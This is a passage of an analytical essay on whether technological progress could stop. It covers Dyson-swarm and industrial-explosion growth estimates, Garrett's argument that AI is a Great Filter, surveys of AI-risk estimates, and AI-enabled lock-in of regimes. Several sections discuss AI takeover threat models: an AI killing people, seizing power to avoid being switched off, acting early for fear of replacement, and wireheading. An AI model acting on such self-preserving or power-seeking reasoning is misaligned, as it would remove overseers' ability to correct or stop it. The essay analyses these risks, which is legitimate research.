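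Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, where sunlight delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. If the panels turn a third of it into useful power, and a tenth of that power launches material into space at 9 million joules per kilogram, they lift about 33 kilograms a second. Half of this material is usable for collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for turning rock into working collectors, and in that time the usable material is enough for roughly 670 new square kilometres. Each new square kilometre can then repeat the process. Building the full swarm, with an area of about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, takes about six such rounds, or 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful calculation gives 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

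Because growth is exponential, large changes to the assumptions shift the date surprisingly little. Doubling the processing time to ten years would delay the swarm by about two decades. But the growth depends entirely on factories that run, repair and copy themselves on another planet. Armstrong and Sandberg thought such automation plausible over the next few millennia. Their 31-year estimate starts when the first square kilometre is working.

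Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) argues that collectors in a finished swarm, surrounding the Sun on all sides, must travel in many different directions, and that only a limited number of belts fit without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg expect small course corrections to be enough to solve this. A swarm that captured only one per cent of the Sun's light would have far more room and would still be large-scale settlement.

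Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, a probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. Collecting the launch energy would still take less than six days, so the timetable would hold. It is more doubtful that anyone could build the rocket. It must burn down to 30 grams as it brakes, but a chain reaction in uranium needs most of a kilogram even in ideal conditions. The probe would therefore need another way to brake at the end.

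Dust matters more at the highest speed, where a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to be sent to each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive. This number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes. Dust inside our galaxy might force the probes to start from staging posts thousands of light-years away, which would take thousands of years to set up. None of this would affect settlement of the solar system or slower trips to nearby stars.

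### An economy that doubles every year

An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production caused by machines building more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one owns. Binder assumes that robots and computer chips replace the workers and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. With 2017 production methods, output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

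Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Robots would remove this limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop work. Even if people consumed half of the economy's output, it would still double every 20 months.

The tables are good evidence about steel, machine tools and electricity, but they contain no evidence that robots can do the work. Binder assumes robots will be able to do it once AI can do every remote job.

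Growth would also start slowly. In Binder's simulation of the early years, electricity generation takes four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. A shortage of precision gearboxes caps humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. At today's average pace, it would take about 28 years to reach ten million humanoids a year. So Binder's timetable requires investment to surge once AI can control the robots, which is plausible but hasn't happened yet.

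### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy production is the slowest part of this economy to copy. With today's methods, solar power plants take about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as it takes to expand them, counting the factories that make them. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder therefore designs a solar power system solely for fast reproduction.

The panels are a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out on the ground and staple down. They last one year instead of 25, which is enough because the system will have replaced itself many times by then. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

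Building this system takes about 900,000 joules for each watt it supplies on average. One watt is 86,400 joules a day, so

payback time = 900,000 / 86,400 ≈ 10.4 days

Factories also take energy to build, and materials take time to pass through them. With both included, the system can double in 16 days at best. Binder tries other designs and adds delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, but the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

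This is the only public example Denain and Ho know of that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Some engineering remains to be done, since the light-absorbing layers are not yet in large-scale production and an important battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also warns that robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains, may limit economic growth more than energy does. Sixteen days is therefore a limit on how fast one sector could grow, and the whole economy would probably grow more slowly.

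Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, make a case for doubling times of about a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and some algae in a couple of hours, so fast copying is possible. Denain and Ho consider this weak evidence about industry. Binder's explanation is that algae can't generate electricity or send it across a country. Atom-by-atom manufacturing would need batteries and cables too, which would keep its doubling time at weeks unless it used all its power where it was generated. The evidence is therefore fairly good that industry could double in a year or two, given capable robots, but it is thinner for a month and mostly speculation for a week.

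### From 20 terawatts to the whole Sun

People use about 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts) of power. The Sun's output is 19 trillion times as large, so power use would have to double about 44 times to match it (log₂(1.9 × 10^13) ≈ 44).

| Energy use reaches | Watts | Doublings from today | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of Binder's panels on all the world's land | 6 × 10^15 | 8 | 8 years | 8 months |
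| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 44 years | 3.7 years |

For comparison, Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows from one square kilometre to full size in 31 years, doubling about 55 times, or once every seven months on average.

Earth has room for only about the first eight doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would have to begin large-scale space settlement within about a decade or stop growing. The other 36 doublings must happen in space, but nearly all the evidence about doubling times comes from industry on Earth.

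### What could break the series

Some materials would run short early. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which Binder's panels use, would last only until about 100 terawatts, barely two doublings from now. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and probably design panels without caesium. Tin would become scarce near 1,000 terawatts, but copper would last until panels covered most of the land.

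People would object long before that. Limiting the plastic film to a tenth of all land would end the series after five doublings, and few countries would allow even that much. Binder argues that some country will always allow it, since a country that lets the robots build would be vastly richer within a few years. But the countries that allow it would still need enough land of their own.

Heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth. Solar panels on the ground add fairly little heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion plants, or power beamed down from space, would add all of their energy as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If people used another 6 × 10^15 watts from such sources, the planet would have to warm by about 3°C to radiate it away. Doubling that power use would raise the warming to about 6°C. This would be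 a strong reason to move industry off the planet rather than to stop building it.

Launch capacity determines how the move to space could begin. If Binder's film worked in orbit, enough of it to supply 20 terawatts would weigh about six million tonnes and take 60,000 flights of 100 tonnes each, not counting cables or steering equipment. A booming economy might manage that once, but each further doubling would take as many flights as all the earlier ones together. Industry in space can keep doubling only if it uses material that is already there. It might then need very little from Earth, since even the 500-tonne replicator would fit into about five flights.

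Distance makes monthly doubling especially hard. Equipment that spends six months in transit could have multiplied 64-fold if it had stayed at home. Solar collectors would have to return the energy used to build them in about a month, a third of Mercury's 88-day orbit. Binder's 16-day estimate assumes factories side by side, and there is no comparable estimate for factories scattered across the solar system. Yearly doubling is much more plausible at those distances, and would still capture the Sun's whole output within about half a century.

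### The sceptics' case

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive and grow without humans. Many sceptics doubt that machines will ever run an economy alone, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this may never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate the clumsiness of today's robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but never write down.

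Binder's answer is that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. This is a good reply for factories on Earth, but a settlement on Mercury would have to automate every task, because it would have no freed workers and a signal from Earth takes at least four minutes to arrive. The Moon is a better place to start, since people on Earth could operate machines there with a delay of less than three seconds.

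A broader scepticism is based on past growth. Cotra notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that growth in the richest economies stayed near 2 per cent a year through electricity, radio and computers, even though people expected each new technology to speed it up. People who believe in fast growth point out that growth was once perhaps 0.1 per cent, so it need not stay at 2 per cent. Each side can also explain the other's mistake, which is partly why long discussion has changed few minds. Someone who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast with Binder, on the EA Forum made the more precise criticism that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism also applies to Armstrong and Sandberg.

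Cost is a weaker objection to space settlement after transformative AI. A Mars city that would take 10 per cent of the world's output today would take about 0.01 per cent once output had doubled ten times. The city would still have little to sell, but a government, a company or a large club of enthusiasts could pay for it without expecting a profit.

The sceptics have a stronger argument when they question demand. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* accepts that monthly doubling is technically possible, but sees no normal economic reason for it. People would have to want the output and be able to afford it after robots had pushed down wages. As an example of another reason, the commenter imagines a leader who fills the solar system with ever larger statues of himself.

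Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation could expand into space without all of its members agreeing to it. Some groups would want to spread life or their religion, others would want to escape from a powerful majority, and the majority might send out its own probes first to stop them. A civilisation might also expand as insurance against disaster, or because it feared that aliens would otherwise take the resources.

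These motives make it likely that somebody would try to settle space. But those people might not control enough energy and launchers in the first few years, and they might want only a few mines and observatories rather than the Sun's whole output. People in a rich and peaceful world might also be in no hurry.

### Machines first, people later

Machines could be sent to other stars much sooner than people. A coilgun that accelerated passengers to half the speed of light at the acceleration of Earth's gravity would have to be 0.15 light-years long, about 9,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A probe that could withstand 10,000 times that acceleration would need a coilgun only about as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers could push a ship without a coilgun, but Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship carrying living people would still weigh thousands of tonnes,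 and they expect it to have a "whole host of social problems". Even a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star.

Within the solar system, a fast-growing robot economy would solve many of the settlers' problems. Robots could bury houses under metres of soil to block radiation, extract oxygen from rock, and store years of spare food. Leaks and crop failures that would kill a small colony would then be minor problems. If low gravity proved harmful, robots could build large rotating habitats instead. With enough industry, people could live in space for long periods soon after the robots arrived.

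But it would still take two decades to see whether children born on Mars grow up healthy, no matter how much industry there is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes more generally that faster technology doesn't speed up human beings or how they learn and decide. If technology advanced ten times as fast as now, two centuries of progress at today's pace would happen during one childhood.

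Human populations also grow slowly. A thousand settlers who doubled their number every 25 years would take 250 years to reach a million. Migration could increase the population much faster, but it depends on how many people want to leave Earth, and fewer may want to if AI makes Earth considerably more pleasant. Machine industry that doubled every year would grow about a million-fold in 20 years. By the time a human settlement was self-sustaining, machines might already have built up the solar system and greatly outnumber people.

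Who controls the machines would determine whether these people have any say in that solar system. A swarm that captured all the Sun's light would leave Earth dark and frozen. Its builders could prevent this by letting less than a billionth of the light through to Earth, if they cared enough to do so.

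## Would human extinction or an AI takeover end progress?

Human extinction would end progress only if no machines remained that could and would do research. One astronomer has proposed that AI regularly destroys both its makers and itself, and that this is why nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere.

### Garrett's argument from the silent sky

Astronomers have searched for extraterrestrial intelligence for more than sixty years without finding any. This is puzzling because the Galaxy is old and has billions of planets. The puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox. One possible explanation is a *Great Filter*, a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. Bostrom points out in *Where Are They?* that the filter could be behind us or ahead of us. If it is behind us, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, the lack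 of aliens is not a bad sign for our future. If it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation like ours from spreading through space.

Michael Garrett thinks AI could be a filter that lies ahead. His argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) can be set out in five steps:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy, and they develop AI and then superintelligence early in their history.
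2. AI advances much faster than space settlement.
3. AI tends to destroy a civilisation that still lives on a single planet.
4. Technical civilisations therefore last less than about 200 years.
5. Only a handful exist at any one time, so we hear nothing.

The second step is plausible for Earth, where general AI will probably arrive before a self-sustaining space settlement. Garrett assumes that the same is true everywhere, although Earth is the only known example.

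Garrett describes two kinds of disaster for the third step. Rival states might put AI in charge of weapons before it is superintelligent, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and AI. Once AI is superintelligent, it might consider people a waste of energy and space and kill them with an engineered virus.

Garrett expects settlements on several planets to reduce the danger, because some could survive and learn from a disaster elsewhere. Spreading out protects better against war than against superintelligence. Missiles fired on Earth wouldn't hit Mars, but a hostile AI could reach a Martian colony's computers by radio in less than half an hour.

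### What the Drake equation adds

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at a given time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of suitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of those that develop advanced technology. L is how long a civilisation keeps communicating.

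Garrett multiplies the first three factors to get about 0.1 new suitable planets a year. He then uses an optimistic value of 0.1 for the next three factors together, so one new technical civilisation appears every century and N = 0.01 × L. If L is 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy contains one or two such civilisations at a time. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett suggested that L might even be below 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when people became able to send signals between the stars, to 2040, when he expects superintelligence.

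The silence is consistent with a short lifetime and with many other possibilities. Garrett acknowledges that biologists prefer values for life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than his. The table compares his value with one a million times smaller.

| Lifetime of a civilisation | Number now, if f_l × f_i × f_t = 0.1 | Number now, if it is 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 0.000002 |
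| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 10 |

With the lower value, the Galaxy would probably be silent even if civilisations lasted a million years, so the equation can't show that they are short-lived. Garrett assumed a short lifetime because of what he expects from AI, then found that this was consistent with the silence.

### An AI that took over should be visible

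The main objection to Garrett's hypothesis is more than a decade older than his paper. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to Robin Hanson's remark that a disaster that stops civilisations from making visible use of the resources in space "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The post also credits the researcher Katja Grace with a more detailed version.

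An AI that displaced its makers would remain after they were gone. If it sought more energy and material, it would spread, and astronomers would see its work just as they would have seen its makers'. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a series on Bostrom's book about superintelligence, draws the same conclusion. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) extends the point to any filter that comes after self-replicating probes, since the probes could continue without the civilisation that launched them.

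Garrett's own numbers strengthen the objection. If one technical civilisation appears every century, about 50 million have appeared in the past five billion years. If even one in a million left behind an AI that spread, the Galaxy would have had 50 such AIs. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, so most would have had more than enough time to reach us.

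The objection doesn't apply to a war that destroys both sides, and Garrett's paper mentions the loss of both biological and machine civilisations. But he also writes that a superintelligence wouldn't need biological support and that machines would be especially suited to space travel. The AI that survives his virus scenario is therefore the kind that ought to be visible. His explanation for the silence works only if nearly all of those 50 million civilisations lost their AI too.

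None of this shows that AI is safe. Technical civilisations might be so rare that ours is the only one in the Galaxy, in which case we can't learn anything about how they end from the fact that we see no others. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues only that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less likely they should think it is that expanding AI is the main danger.

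### Could AI be out there without our noticing?

One reply is that AI might expand almost as fast as light. A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated that an AI crossing the 100,000 light-years of the Galaxy at 99.9 per cent of light speed would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion, so people would have very little time to see it coming. Another commenter answered that if such AIs were common, one would probably have reached Earth long before humans evolved. I find this answer convincing, because fast expansion explains why we wouldn't see an AI on its way, but not why none has arrived.

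Garrett has since proposed a different explanation for the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations may last a very long time but soon switch to technology that we can't detect. He models technology as growing exponentially, so the time during which we could detect a civilisation is

detection window = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

K_min is the lowest level of technology we could detect, K_max is the highest, and α is the growth rate. Garrett assumes K_max is a million times K_min, or about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, the window lasts about 500 years. If it doubles every five years, the window lasts about 100 years, and if it doubles every year, only about 20.

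He calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with self-destruction, because technology continues to progress after the signals fade. But the filter explains a lack of radio signals better than a lack of visible industry. Energy that a civilisation uses eventually becomes heat, and Garrett (2026) accepts in *SETI's blind spot* that waste heat from huge structures would remain detectable whatever technology produced it. An infrared survey of other galaxies found no obvious case of a civilisation using much of the starlight.

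AI might also spread without using much energy. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that it would be everywhere but thinly spread, and would avoid detectable activity because it wastes resources. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would need only 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or about two seconds of world energy use. Small, inactive probes could already be in the solar system undetected, since hardly anyone has looked for them.

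Or AI might stay at home. The astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that AI would make civilisations more rational, and that they would then lose interest in expansion for the sake of prestige. Ivliev replies that they would still want backups. If p is the chance that a local catastrophe destroys a civilisation, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of sending probes, then probes are worthwhile when

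p × V > c

For example, a civilisation that would spend a whole year's energy to survive, and that faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction, should be willing to spend up to 1 per cent of a year's energy on probes. Some civilisations might still refuse, but Ivliev considers it unlikely that all would. He concludes that probably no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space has ever existed within reach of us.

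### People die and machines carry on

After an AI takeover, technological progress on Earth would continue under the AI if it could sustain itself and had some use for research. The AI might not have to kill people, since it could keep them alive but powerless, or have them run its factories until robots could replace them.

AI's ability to sustain itself depends on robots as much as on intelligence, because it would need to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years, while Lee thinks it may never happen. AI's recent success at research is good evidence that it could make discoveries, but much weaker evidence that it could do physical work such as repairing power lines.

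Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, make a strong case that progress would continue afterward. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to their book, explains why their fictional AI pushes technology to the limits of physics. They regard the particular inventions as speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to those limits. It might, for instance, draw hydrogen out of stars and fuse it more efficiently in reactors. The usual reason to expect such progress is that more energy and better tools help with almost any goal, from proving theorems to making paperclips.

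But some goals may need no further discoveries. An AI might find a way to set its own reward signal to the maximum, which researchers call *wireheading*. It would then have little reason to study new physics. Unless it cared only about the next hour, it might still want to protect its hardware from asteroids or rival AIs, which could require a great deal of research.

The argument that some civilisations would surely expand is less useful here, because one dominant AI with unusual goals would be enough to stop progress on Earth, whereas explaining a silent galaxy requires almost every AI to lack ambition.

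However, an AI that wants very little also has less reason to take over. It would probably take over only to stop people from switching it off. An AI that seizes power for a larger purpose is more likely to continue research, so I expect most deliberate takeovers to lead to further progress.

AIs that don't seek power may be the most likely to let technological progress stop. If a pandemic killed everyone after robots had learned to run the economy, AI agents that only follow instructions might keep the factories open for centuries but develop nothing new, because no one would be left to ask them to.

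### People die and no capable AI survives

Weapons would end technological progress only if they caused human extinction, either by killing everyone or by leaving so few people that the rest died out, and if no AI that could continue research survived.

AI could contribute to human extinction without having hostile goals. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He thinks many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, even though humans could use the same technologies to destroy themselves.

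Destroying both people and AI with a single weapon would be hard. Nuclear war could wreck data centres and power grids, but it might spare people in remote parts of the southern hemisphere. An engineered virus could spread more widely, but to kill everyone it would have to reach isolated islands and research stations, and it wouldn't damage computers. Several weapons used together would be more dangerous.

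Today, any weapon that killed everyone would also end AI, because power grids would soon fail without workers. Once machines can maintain themselves, killing everyone will no longer be enough to end AI. The danger of truncation is therefore greatest while AI can help someone make such a weapon but can't yet keep running without people. This period could be short if Cotra is right about the timing, but it may never end if Lee is right.

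### AI outlives people but can't replace its chips

An AI might also outlive the last people and then slowly break down. Data centres need replacement chips, and nobody has shown that machines can run the whole chip supply chain without people.

A cautious AI wouldn't kill the people it depended on, so their deaths would require a mistake, a disaster the AI didn't cause, or a reason for it to act early, such as fear that people were about to replace it with a different AI. The first AI could then end up in control of a world it couldn't maintain.

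If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the AI could manage with 1 per cent of the original number, it would still have about 44 years to learn how to make more (0.9^44 ≈ 0.01). It might last longer by keeping spare chips switched off. The replacements could be much worse than today's best chips, as long as they could run the AI. But the AI would need robots to do the work, and those would wear out too.

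An AI would find it harder to survive in space than on Earth. Ivliev notes that no existing system in space can repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth, and guesses that fully autonomous space industry is 50 to 200 years away. On Earth, an AI would inherit warehouses, working power stations and cities full of spare parts. I think an AI with plenty of capable robots would probably survive, but one with only data centres would probably fail.

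### Civilisation collapses and has to recover

A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would still leave about 80 million. Progress would stop permanently only if these survivors or their descendants died out or remained stuck at a low level of technology.

Jones's model gives a rough idea of the delay if the survivors kept their knowledge. Suppose research depends on the number of people, and the population grows by 1 per cent a year after the catastrophe. It returns to its old size after about 460 years, during which people do as much research as today's population would in 100. The catastrophe therefore delays progress by about 360 years. If the population grows by only 0.1 per cent a year, which is closer to growth rates before the industrial revolution, the delay is about 3,600 years.

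The survivors would probably lose some knowledge as well. They would also find less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrial societies did, which could make it harder to industrialise again. But they could take metal from abandoned cities and learn from surviving books. A few working computers with AI models might help them make fertiliser and antibiotics, if they could keep the power on.

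Nobody has seen a global industrial civilisation collapse, so there is no direct evidence of how often one would recover. Garrett mentions natural disasters that force a "technological restart", but treats them only as interruptions. If people did recover, they could eventually build advanced AI again and might face the same dangers. They might be more careful the second time if they knew what had caused the collapse.

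### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

The best-known estimate comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because some researchers gave much higher numbers than most.

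Newer surveys use different definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. They gave separate estimates for if AI remains a capable assistant and if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament about extinction alone.

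| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Earlier forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| Experts in 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Experts in 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% (median) |

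In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. But those kinds include fraud and loss of privacy, and a catastrophe in one of them needn't threaten humanity's survival.

Individual estimates range from near 0 to near 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent and Yudkowsky above 95 per cent. Averages depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

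*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of this risk from 241 language models. I wouldn't treat this as much extra evidence, since the models learned from text that already contained people's estimates.

### Why these numbers don't measure the risk of a stop

People often call their estimate of the probability of an AI disaster "p(doom)". *Varieties of Doom* argues that this term mixes several different ideas, and these have very different implications for technological progress. A future in which AI rules over powerless people counts as permanent disempowerment, but research might advance faster than ever. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people to continue research.

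To estimate how likely AI is to end progress through extinction or disempowerment, one would have to multiply two probabilities:

P(stop) = P(extinction or disempowerment) × P(no research continues afterwards)

If research ended in one in five of these futures, the researchers' median of 5 per cent would imply a 1 per cent chance that progress stops, and their mean of 16.2 per cent would imply about 3 per cent. One in five is only an illustration, because none of these surveys included a question about what machines would do afterwards. The fraction should probably be higher for a disaster in the next few years, while AI still depends on people, and lower once robots can run the economy.

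The result would still be only part of the total probability that progress stops. It leaves out wars and pandemics that don't involve AI, a collapse that people survive but never recover from, and futures in which everyone lives but a government permanently bans research.

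## Could progress be stopped on purpose?

People have given up particular technologies, sometimes for decades, but nobody has ever stopped technological progress as a whole. A permanent halt would need somebody who wanted one and could keep everyone else from starting again. AI might make such a halt much easier to enforce.

### Is technology discovered or chosen?

Mechanize thinks people have little say in which technologies they get. It argues that the technology tree is "discovered, not forged", partly because inventors often reach the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. On this view, an inventor who holds back only lets someone else go first. Mechanize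 also notes that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials when they met in 1519, after more than 10,000 years apart.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies often don't use technologies they could. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. This is usually explained by their lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but they could have used wheelbarrows without any. Drago also argues that governments can change the order of inventions. They subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal, because they saw the harm coal was doing.

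These examples are good evidence against a fixed order, but weaker evidence that humanity could do without a useful technology forever, since wheels are now common in Mexico City. Drago objects that "everything arrives eventually" can't be proved false. That is a fair objection to a theory of history, but the question here is whether anyone will ever build a city on Mars, however long it takes.

Simultaneous discovery is also incomplete evidence, because it counts only the inventions that somebody made. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back, because technologies that were never built are easier to forget than new weapons. Its examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of these might never have worked, though, so abandoning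 them may not have taken much restraint.

Mechanize also makes the narrower claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is more plausible, and AI would clearly offer such advantages. Drago considers the claim circular, because a defender can always say that a technology people gave up didn't offer them. The claim is useful only if someone judges a technology's advantages before knowing whether people will give it up.

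*Human agency at stake* separates two claims in Mechanize's essay: that people discover the technology tree, and that they don't control their path through it. The first could be true without the second, just as a fixed map doesn't determine where a traveller goes. Kulveit adds that humanity may become better coordinated, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its path. All the historical evidence comes from a divided world, so we can infer little from it about which technologies a united world could choose not to develop.

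### Three refusals

The Apollo programme ended without any law or treaty against it. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at over 4 per cent in 1966 and fell to about 1 per cent within a decade. The agency cancelled three planned landings in 1970, the year after the first one, because the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and the money had other uses. Drago cites Apollo as proof that a government can pull a technology forward by decades. Apollo also shows that such a technology can lapse for half a century simply because it has no paying customers.

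Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms is the most famous case, but much of the story is wrong. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, a professor of English, claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637. Verfassungsblog also lists a 250-year ban on firearms among its examples. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject this account. A 1588 decree ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, but officials mostly enforced it against swords, which marked warrior status. In 1687, villagers in one domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. Villagers used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops.

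Japanese guns did stop improving for about two centuries, because the government controlled the workshops and no rival tested its army. The Tokugawa government, which ruled from 1603 to 1868, restricted gun-making and foreign trade, and the country had hardly any wars. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for transport and tourism, gunsmiths kept supplying the government but didn't develop flintlocks, percussion caps or breech-loading cartridges. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to buy and copy modern weapons.

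Human cloning may be the best example of a worldwide refusal to use a technology. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned human cloning. A 2005 United Nations declaration against it isn't binding. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Mechanize accepts this as an apparent counterexample, but replies that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. The reply is convincing, because a ban can last without much policing when few people want to break it. The cloning ban is therefore weak evidence that a ban would last on a technology many people wanted to use.

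AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for harder cases, where people held back a technology despite its apparent value. One is geoengineering, which might reduce global warming by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say nobody has shown that it is safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. Nuclear power faced a similar circular problem. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, so companies built fewer of them and didn't learn to make them cheaper.

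So disapproval can hold back something very valuable, even without a world government. AI Impacts thinks the biggest weakness of this evidence is that everyone would have shared the benefits of a cooler planet, so no single company or country had an overwhelming reason to defy the critics, whereas AI companies can sell what they make. Opponents of nuclear power achieved something by blocking half the plants, but blocking half the projects to build a dangerous AI might achieve nothing if one such system is enough to cause a global disaster.

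### How AI could make a halt permanent

These refusals would look impressive even if they had lasted only a few centuries. To prevent space settlement forever, a ban must last as long as there is anyone who could break it. If a regime enforcing it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. Even if the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, the regime would probably fall within 10,000 years.

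Regimes fall because rulers die, their successors want something else, officials and soldiers stop obeying, or stronger neighbours invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to remove nearly all of these causes, though they don't predict that this will happen. Their argument has four steps.

First, the founders must preserve their aims. Written laws are a poor way to do this, since judges have to interpret them in situations that nobody foresaw. The founders could instead store a whole digital mind, either an AI that understood their aims in detail or a digital copy of a human brain. Centuries later, the regime could start a fresh copy, ask it how to handle a new case, and then delete it so that the experience never changed the original.

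Second, the regime must prevent its stored goals from drifting. It can keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any that differ from the majority. Suppose it compares them once a year, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in that time. The method then fails only if more than half the copies are corrupted in the same year.

| Number of copies | Chance of failure each year | Average time until failure |
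|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2.9 million years |
| 15 | 6 × 10^−13 | 1.7 trillion years |
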